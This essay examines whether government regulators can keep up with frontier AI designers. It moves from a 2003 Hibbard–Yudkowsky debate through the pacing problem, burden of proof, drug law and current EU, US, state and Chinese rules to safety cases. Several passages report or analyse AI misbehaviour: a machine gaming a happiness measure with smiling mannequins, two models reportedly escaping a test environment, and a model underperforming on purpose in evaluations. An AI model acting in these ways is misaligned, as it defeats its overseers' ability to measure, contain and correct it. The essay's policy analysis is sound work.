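# Can government regulation of AI design keep pace with the designers it inspects?

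## The argument that regulators will understand because designers must satisfy them

Under government regulation of AI design, public officials examine how a company builds an AI system and can stop the work if they think the system is unsafe. Governments already regulate nuclear reactors and airliners in roughly this way. Critics have long objected that officials could never follow what AI designers showed them. One early reply comes from a May 2003 mailing-list argument between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both men expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and thought that a badly designed machine of that kind could be a catastrophe. They disagreed about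 whether a government could do anything useful to prevent it.

### The exchange of May 2003

The Institute's position was two years old by then. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length plan for building AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He expected a committee to enforce whatever guidelines its members found most plausible, and he thought those would be wrong because people picture an AI as a captive that wants to break loose and so ask for unbreakable restraints. He also doubted that a review board of eminent scientists would help. It would do some good only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and he weighed that benefit against the chaos of the board enforcing its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to trust that the smartest researchers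 would have the most advanced projects.

Yudkowsky's objection about verification has held up better than his others. Some design rules are easy to check. An inspector can establish, for example, whether a self-replicating device encrypts its own blueprint. Yudkowsky thought the rules that mattered for AI would be harder to check, like a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that looks modular but probably isn't. He did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI and also let a court objectively verify compliance.

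Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the computers' owners would build in their own aims, which were profit for corporations and power for governments. He argued that individual researchers could not prevent this, however good their intentions, and that only a public movement could, by pressing for regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

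In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the thread that grew out of the critique, Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day by rejecting six assumptions he attributed to Hibbard. One was that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. Yudkowsky added that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. Hibbard answered that people expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that he had never claimed regulating AI would be simple.

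On 26 May, Hibbard listed the objections with his answers. The first objection was that "Government employees are too stupid to understand designs." He cited as counterexamples the people who worked on the Manhattan Project and those finding cures for diseases. He also argued that regulators would understand the designs "because the burden will be on the designers to satisfy regulators", as with any dangerous technology. If some clever designers refused to cooperate, he added, others just as clever would agree to.

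He answered the other objections briefly. One was that rules would hinder the projects that obeyed them and let uncooperative ones win. He replied that an outlaw project would also be hindered, because it would have to hide its computers and staff. He called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the democracies would succeed first, since they were richer and increasingly used to working together. He granted that nobody could trace an AI's thoughts in detail, but held that people could still make the general prediction that it would pursue the values its designers had given it. The last objection was that regulation would prevent AI from ever becoming more intelligent than regulators could understand. He replied that safe AIs would be able to design and check other AIs.

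Yudkowsky, unmoved, challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds, and added that every previous advocate of regulation had failed this test. On 29 May Hibbard tried, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. His draft covered any learning machine above a certain computing speed, which he guessed should be 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Single chips have since reached that speed. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the quantity that its learning works to increase. A separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, would measure it.

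He sketched two enforcement regimes. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such machines. Under the looser one, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors. In both, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

Yudkowsky objected to the draft within hours. He argued that a machine could satisfy the happiness measure by drugging people or by manufacturing vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins, and that the design would appear to work until the machine had the power to do this. Hibbard quoted the objection the next morning and replied that a truly intelligent machine would form a richer model of what makes people happy, and would no more choose mannequins than he would replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording.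 Yudkowsky had also written that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard disagreed, but thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whom they trusted.

### Six premises

Hibbard's answer depends on six assumptions, although it is only a few lines long and easy to agree with.

1. A government can place the burden of proof on designers. The burden of proof is the rule that settles who must produce the evidence and who loses if the evidence is not enough.
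2. Designers can demonstrate that a system is safe.
3. People who did not build the system can check the demonstration.
4. Governments can find enough of these people.
5. They can check fast enough.
6. Governments can enforce the verdict.

He stated the first premise outright, and the argument rests mainly on it. A designer always knows things about a system that a reviewer, the person who judges the safety evidence for the government, does not. In an ordinary investigation, the designer may gain from the reviewer's ignorance. But a designer who needs the reviewer's agreement before going ahead has a reason to explain. This incentive is real, and it answers the crude form of the objection, in which a lone official tries to work out a design unaided. It also affects how strongly Yudkowsky's point about review boards applies. A board has to be better than the best designers to improve on their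 ideas, but it might need less ability to decide only whether it has heard a convincing case. How much less is an open question. The incentive also rewards designers for satisfying the reviewer, which they can do with an argument that is clear and well documented but wrong.

Hibbard also argued for enforcement, at greater length than for anything else in his draft. He wrote about chips that would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, police informers, and treaties with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he called enforcement "a hard problem", and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, thought it insoluble in the long run. Hibbard (2006) reported in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that Kurzweil had written that a greater intelligence would always get around the controls of a lesser one. Hibbard's answer was to design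 machines that do not want to harm people, which means regulation again depends on showing that the machines are safe.

His argument about staffing is incomplete. The Manhattan Project shows that very able people will work for a government, at least in a war, but not that enough of them will take jobs reading other people's safety evidence year after year.

He mostly took for granted that designers can demonstrate safety and that outsiders can check the demonstration. He was confident because he thought an AI's behaviour follows from its values, and that those values are a distinct part of the design. If so, a reviewer need only inspect that part and confirm that the machine learns and reasons accurately. But the designer's task changed between 26 and 29 May. In the first message, designers had to satisfy regulators that their designs were safe, while in the draft rule they had to convince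 inspectors that their designs complied with the regulation. Compliance is much easier to check, but it ensures safety only if the rule itself is adequate. In Yudkowsky's mannequin example, the machine complies with the rule perfectly.

The premise about speed rested on Hibbard's forecast that AI would progress gradually. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, had said that regulation and careful peer review might be relevant if AI arrived gradually, but would offer much less if one system suddenly improved itself out of reach. Hibbard accepted the distinction. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades off, because no research at the time was making real progress in connecting words to experience of the world. He expected more years or decades to pass between those machines and the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence climbs very quickly to very high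 levels. He thought the climb would be slowed by technical obstacles and by the amount of experience a mind needs before it can judge well.

Two years later, Hibbard (2005) was more guarded. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, he conceded that if the interval was very short, the public might not have time to settle on a policy before those who controlled the machines also controlled the world. He still saw grounds for hope, since complex technologies often run late and a machine would need long and conspicuous contact with people to learn about them. Neither piece considers that checking could be too slow even without a sudden leap, if designers release a new system every few months and a proper review takes a year.

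Hibbard never offered his scheme as a guarantee. He thought a ban was impossible and unregulated AI was almost certain to end badly, so he saw regulation as the best of several bad options. Someone who agrees with him about the alternatives may accept a version of the argument in which several premises are only partly true.

### How a frontier model gets its behaviour

Both men wrote of an AI "design" as something whose important features a person could specify and, in Hibbard's view, inspect. The word fits today's systems only loosely. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding assistants. It is essentially a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. A training program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of what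 comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write, translate and program. In later rounds, people or other programs score the model's answers and its attempts at tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the model's behaviour. An inspector can find the line in tax software that calculates a deduction and check whether it is right, but a frontier model has no line that determines how it responds to, say, a request for help making a poison. The model computes its response from its weights, and a reviewer who had all the files could not learn just by reading them what the model will do in each case.

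Hibbard anticipated part of this, since his machines were also meant to learn their behaviour. He expected their values, however, to be in a component that an inspector could examine. A reviewer today can examine the scoring that a designer used in training, but the scoring does not determine what the model learned. Two models can earn the same scores for different reasons and behave differently in new situations. This problem is close to the worry behind the mannequins, and it makes the premise that designers can demonstrate safety much harder to accept than it seemed in 2003.

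### What it means to keep pace

People who say that regulators cannot keep pace with AI may mean any of three things. Reviewers may not know enough about the systems designers are building now to judge the evidence for them. There may be too few reviewers for the number of systems and the hours each review takes. Or regulators may not update the rules quickly enough for the thresholds and tests that reviewers apply to still pick out the dangerous systems.

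Understanding systems, reviewing them promptly and updating the rules are separate tasks, and a regulator can manage one and fail at another. Ten expert reviewers with two hundred systems in the queue will understand only the few they reach. A large and expert office can work promptly through a checklist that is two generations of models out of date. Hibbard's point about the burden of proof bears on understanding. It does little to shorten the queue and may lengthen it, because reviewers have to read all the evidence that designers now have a reason to produce. He offered only a caution about updating. His draft listed developments that would upset it, including a program that reaches human-level intelligence with far less computing power than his threshold, and he concluded that any strategy would have to be adaptable.

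Scholars of technology law call the general difficulty the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of the internet, credits Larry Downes with the best statement of it. In a 2009 book, Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes was mostly pleased about this, but Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, was not. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant added that the law was if anything getting slower, with legislatures in gridlock and agencies weighed down by their own procedures. He saw this leaving some problems under rules that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight.

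In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland recounts an example from Marchant that involves no exotic technology. The US Congress tied its requirements for cleaning up ozone pollution to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in the standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. The agency did not lack knowledge, but Congress had written a rule that could not take new knowledge into account, and cleverer reviewers would not have fixed that.

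The pacing problem concerns speed, but an older idea, about timing, would cause trouble even for a quick government. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as the book says in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's own example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design cheaply, but no one could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. By the time people knew about both, whole economies had grown up around the car as it was.

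Hibbard's plan only partly addresses this dilemma. He opposed regulating the AI research of 2003, which he thought would be counterproductive, and expected political pressure for rules only when machines began to startle people with their intelligence. That is late in Collingridge's sense, and Hibbard was counting on public fear to overcome the companies and investors who would by then have a stake in the technology. His burden of proof addresses the early half of the dilemma, because a designer who must show that a system is safe before going further has to produce knowledge about harms sooner than anyone otherwise would. Technology Liberation Front notes that many scholars favour this type of remedy, holding back an innovation until its developers can prove it harmless, but complains that they seldom supply a detailed blueprint, which is much the same as Yudkowsky's challenge.

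Collingridge himself argued instead that, since mistakes are certain, societies should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that being able to correct a decision also costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much about it was already familiar. Similarly, the effects of a new AI model are easier to forecast when it closely resembles the last one than when it can do something no earlier model could.

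Control of technology since 1980 has also worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that knowledge and control are in tension but holds that history refutes the extreme claim that control always fails. In the article's account, civil aviation and nuclear power both have strong safety records, even though Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the worst case. It attributes much of this success to a modest number of facilities or highly standard designs, managed by technically competent organisations that can build in several layers of protection. The article also lists the kinds of risk that governments have handled badly, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". Frontier AI shares features with both groups. A few wealthy companies train the models in very large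 computing centres, much as Hibbard foresaw, which makes control easier. But the models' capabilities are open-ended, unlike a reactor's output, so AI inspectors would have a harder job than the nuclear inspectors Hibbard cited.

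## What it means to put the burden of proof on the designer

Hibbard never specified what the burden on designers would be. Lawyers divide a burden of proof into the burden of production, the duty to supply the evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the reviewer is still in doubt. The law also needs a default for cases where the reviewer has not decided by the time the designer wants to go ahead.

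A government can place one of these burdens on the designer and keep the others for itself. For example, a company might have to give a reviewer thousands of pages of documents about a model but still be free to release it, whatever the reviewer thinks of the documents.

### A reviewer who is 80% sure

Suppose a reviewer has read all the evidence and is 80% sure that a design is safe. If the rule requires 95% confidence in safety, the reviewer must refuse it. If the state can stop a release only by showing that danger is more likely than not, the design goes ahead, because the reviewer puts the chance of danger at 20%. The two rules lead to the same decision only when the reviewer is at least 95% sure of safety or less than 50% sure. Between those figures, where an honest reviewer of a new technology will often be, the decision depends on who has the burden of persuasion.

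The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Releasing the system is the better bet when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). A 50% threshold is therefore right if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a 95% threshold is right if a wrongful release is 19 times worse than a wrongful refusal. Even 95% is probably too low if a wrongful release could kill thousands of people and a refusal would cause a few months' delay, but it is far too high for a slightly better spelling checker.

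The burden of persuasion also affects whether the reviewer's 80% confidence ever changes. A designer who needs 95% has a reason to run more tests and explain them better, but one who only needs more than 50% has already won, and more evidence can only hurt. The state would then have to find the flaws by itself, a situation Yudkowsky thought hopeless.

A deadline can put the burden of proof back on the state. Suppose the standard is still 95%, but approval is automatic after 60 days. On the sixtieth day, the reviewer is 80% sure and has a third of the file left to read. If the reviewer does nothing, the system is released without having met the standard. To stop it, the reviewer has to write a refusal in time and be ready to defend it on appeal.

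Automatic approval also undermines the designer's incentive to explain the system clearly, because a long and confusing file uses up the reviewer's time. If the system stays off the market until the reviewer approves it, confusion costs the designer money. A government that wants clear explanations should therefore care as much about what happens when the reviewer hasn't decided as about the standard of proof. The drawback of requiring approval is that a timid or understaffed agency can block a safe system by failing to act, and no official has to justify the decision.

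### How US drug law moved the burden

Congress tried several of these arrangements on medicines. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. The government could act only afterwards, mainly over false labels. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent, and did not test the mixture for toxicity. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had grounds to seize it only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

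The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company, known as the sponsor, now had to file an application with reports of its safety tests. The FDA could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. On paper, the sponsor had both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. But the default favoured the sponsor, because an application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the FDA stepped in, and the FDA could extend its review only to 180 days.

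The thalidomide case showed how much that default mattered. In September 1960 the firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin, but she had no proof of harm and only 60 days to act. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, while the company complained to her superiors. This kept the burden of proof on the company, when under the statute it would otherwise have shifted to the FDA. By the end of 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had connected the drug with severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application. But the law barely regulated drugs at the experimental stage, so Kelsey could do nothing about the more than two million tablets that the company had already distributed to American doctors as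 an experimental drug.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval of new drugs. The FDA still has 180 days by statute to approve an application or offer the sponsor a hearing, but if it runs late, the drug stays off the market. The amendments also required sponsors to show that a drug worked, by "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and brought the trials themselves under FDA supervision. Under the current rules, however, a sponsor may begin small, supervised tests on people without waiting for approval, 30 days after filing its plans, unless the FDA objects.

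A drug's sponsor today submits full reports of its animal and human studies, the drug's composition, a description of how and where it will be made, and the proposed label. The human trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The sponsor has already given some patients the drug and others a placebo or an older treatment, often under a plan it discussed with the FDA beforehand, so the agency's reviewers do not have to discover for themselves what the drug does in the body. They check whether the trial was sound and can rerun the statistics on the sponsor's data.

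The method works even when nobody understands the drug. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still argue about how it works. This is encouraging for Hibbard's argument, since the designers of frontier models also poorly understand what goes on inside them. But medical researchers had been running randomised controlled trials since the 1940s, so when Congress demanded proof in 1962, there was already a widely accepted way to supply it. Hibbard assumed that AI designers would have something comparable.

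### Where the EU puts the burden

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on designers of general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its designer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law (DLA Piper, 2025). The designer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the presumption stands unless it persuades the Commission. The designer does have the burden of persuasion here, but the only consequence of failing is that it must meet some stricter duties.

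Under those duties, the designer must test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out these duties in more detail. A designer that signs the code's safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept. Before release, it writes a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. The designer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the day of release. A designer that does not sign the code must show that it complies by other adequate means.

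This report is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. But the designer decides what counts as safe enough. The Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models, so the designer can build, use or sell one without waiting for the AI Office to agree that it is safe enough.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the EU AI Office's powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. But the Commission can order a designer to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The state therefore has to build the case, and the model may already be in use by the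 time it does.

The evidence also doesn't always reach the office when it is needed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

Another part of the Act does require providers of AI for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before sale. This is a formal check against the Act's requirements, and most providers may carry it out themselves. 高 reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

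### The US order and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, mainly concerns the use of AI for hacking (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Designers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

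The order puts almost none of the burden on designers. A participating company hands over a model, and the government has to find out what is wrong with it. Officials do not then approve or reject the model, because the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A designer may proceed when the 30 days end, or without taking part at all.

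The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major designers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also says participants may face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models. Such questions would bring the scheme closer to what Hibbard had in mind, but only for companies willing to answer them.

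The administration finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the test metrics or a starting date. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

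By then more than 25 organisations from the left and right had written to the White House to ask for the framework's release. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) recounts their complaint that officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Secrecy has some justification, because a published hacking benchmark would give attackers ideas and allow designers to train their models to the test. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure and the kind of result that causes concern. Designers cannot show that they meet a standard they have never seen, and revealing it only to the largest companies gives those companies an advantage unrelated to safety.

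The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further problem that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that independent research centres under government contract assess the evidence and that the agencies make the final decision. It accepts that this would take more time and money.

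The administration could stop a model without using the new framework. On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, it issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company complained that the directive did not specify the national security concerns. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

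Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. The government's doubts had kept Anthropic under restrictions for 18 days. Yet by Anthropic's account, the government had not told the company what it needed to show, and the government had not had to prove any danger before acting. Hibbard's incentive works poorly in such a case, because a designer cannot answer an objection that nobody has stated. The directive may still push companies to cooperate in advance. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order in its title as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

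### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places heavier duties on designers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping with a biological weapon or escaping its designer's control. By the day it releases a new model, a company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers.

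The designer must produce evidence, but it does not have to persuade an official before release. It also sets its own danger thresholds. Its framework must describe how it sets them, but California does not prescribe where they should be. A company can change its framework first and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. If it breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, but the state would have to prove the violation in court. The legislature acknowledged that it was relying on the companies, writing in the bill's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

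SB 53 covers internal deployment, a designer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Large designers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. That is more than the FDA received about thalidomide's experimental tablets. But these provisions don't give the office the power to tell a designer to stop.

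New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large designers to release a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", though the state would still have had to prove the risk in court. The governor negotiated changes, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article with duties modelled closely on California's. Unlike California, New York requires designers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, but neither the transparency rules nor the reporting rules have it decide anything before a model is released. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and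 the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### China's filing system

China comes closest to making a designer wait for clearance before launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That covers most public chatbots. The older algorithm rules that the Measures refer to allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service starts. In practice, though, the company launches once the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and its local branches have examined its documents, tested the model and cleared the filing.

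The company also knows roughly what it has to show. A technical standard from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard with similar tests replaced this one in November 2025.

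Officials in Beijing have therefore put production, persuasion and the default largely on the designer, and many companies have met the burden. They can do so because the tests are narrow, covering what a model says, above all about politics, along with discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass all of them and still be able to help a skilled attacker break into a power grid. The Measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory's most capable model may not need a filing.

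| Regime | What the designer must produce | Who decides on release | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962, for comparison | Full reports of tests for safety and effectiveness | The FDA | The drug stays off the market |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Documentation, tests and risk assessments; under the code, a report justifying release | The designer | Release goes ahead |
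| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; volunteers give up to 30 days' access | The designer | Release goes ahead |
| California's SB 53 | Its own safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments | The designer | Release goes ahead |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The designer | Release goes ahead |
| China's filing system | A security assessment, test results and filing documents | In practice, the Cyberspace Administration | Public launch waits |

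None of these AI regimes requires a designer to prove that a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control before going ahead. The EU and the two American states have moved much of the burden of production to the designer, which is a real change from 2003, when a designer did not have to give the public any safety evidence. But they still let the designer decide whether to release a model, which removes the incentive Hibbard was counting on.

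### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

A government that went further would face the objection that demanding proof nobody can supply amounts to a ban. Suppose that the best evidence anyone could gather about a frontier model would leave a careful reviewer 80% sure that it was safe. The 95% rule would then stop every such model, however honest and careful its designer. Legislators would have banned frontier AI without voting on a ban, through a rule that looked like a moderate request for evidence. The objection is reasonable, because no set of tests can establish that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, and a critic can always think of a situation that the designer did not test.

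Even a burden that designers can meet may delay useful products or keep them from being made. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the flow of new medicines by more than half, though other researchers replied that the decline had begun before the law. It is hard to count the patients who would have benefited from a drug that never arrived, and reviewers seldom get the blame for them. The same would be true of people who would have benefited from AI systems that designers abandoned or delayed. A heavy burden also favours large companies, which can afford the evidence.

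Supporters of a burden of proof can reply that the law could require proof of something narrower than general safety, as drug law does. A sponsor must show that a drug is safe "under the conditions prescribed, recommended, or suggested" on its label, and reviewers weigh its harms against its benefits. They will approve a cancer drug with side effects they would never tolerate in a headache pill. Similarly, a reviewer who is only 80% sure that an AI model is safe might be 97% sure that it will not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, as long as the company runs it on its own computers and filters its answers. The reviewer could then approve it for that use but refuse to let the company publish the weights, since anyone who downloaded them could remove the filters.

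This reply shows that a burden of proof need not be a ban, but it works less well for AI than for medicines. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, but a drug has a limited number of plausible uses. A frontier model sells because customers can use it for almost anything, so a short list of approved uses would remove much of its value and be hard to police. Somebody must also decide how much risk is "enough". If regulators set the level too strictly, no designer can pass. California and the EU's code go to the other extreme and let designers set the level themselves, so designers can usually meet it.

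For the most dangerous systems, some supporters would accept that consequence. They would say the rule exists to refuse permission when a designer cannot show that its machine is unlikely to kill a great many people. If the possible harm is large enough, wrongly approving a system is a worse mistake than wrongly refusing one, which supports their position. But a burden of proof differs from a ban only if some obtainable evidence would satisfy the reviewer, and regulators should be able to describe that evidence in advance. The FDA can tell a sponsor what a successful application would contain. A regulator who cannot do the same for a frontier model is enforcing a ban, perhaps a justified one, and should defend it as a ban.

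## What a designer can demonstrate about an AI system's safety

Putting the burden of proof on designers works only if they can obtain evidence that would satisfy a reviewer. Other dangerous industries often present such evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the history of this practice. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a design was safe by following set rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that this approach gave companies little reason to think through all the dangers of their own systems. The safety case emerged as an alternative.

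Hibbard's draft rule was of the older type because designers only had to show that they complied with it. A safety case requires the designer to argue that the system is safe. Following a rule supports that argument only if the designer can explain why the rule prevents harm.

### How a safety case works

The designer first states an objective. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The designer then describes the setting, including who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The model in the illustration is open to anyone with a free account, and an AI assistant reports suspicious use to staff. The safety argument holds only in that setting. It allows for some improvement in the model after release, as people find better ways to prompt it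 and connect it to tools, but if the model improves more than that, the designer must write a new argument.

Next, the designer splits the objective into smaller claims, and splits those again, until each is narrow enough for a test or a document to support it. The designer also states the assumptions behind the argument and its own confidence in each claim. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so a missing step counts against the designer.

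Some engineers have criticised safety cases for giving false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### A small case about biological weapons

Suppose a designer wants to show that its new chatbot gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. To make "meaningful" precise, the designer claims that the chatbot less than doubles the chance that a person with no laboratory training would succeed. The claim assumes that the model runs only on the company's own computers and that filters check every question and answer.

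The designer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help a novice much, or that the filters would stop it from helping. The table sets out the steps, each of which can fail.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the practical knowledge that a novice needs | Exam questions on laboratory methods, written by specialists | The testers did not get the model's best work out of it, the questions miss hands-on skills, or the model underperformed on purpose |
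| Novices who use the model do little better than novices who search the internet | A randomised trial with volunteers on harmless stand-in tasks | The trial had too few volunteers, or the company has since improved the model |
| The filters stop dangerous requests | Hired attackers try to get round them | Real attackers are more numerous and more patient, and they share what works |
| Nobody can use the model without the filters | A security audit, in which hired hackers try to steal the weights | The hackers miss a flaw, or an employee leaks the weights |
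| The company will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring of use, and a date on which the case expires | The monitors miss a new method, or the company goes on relying on an expired case |

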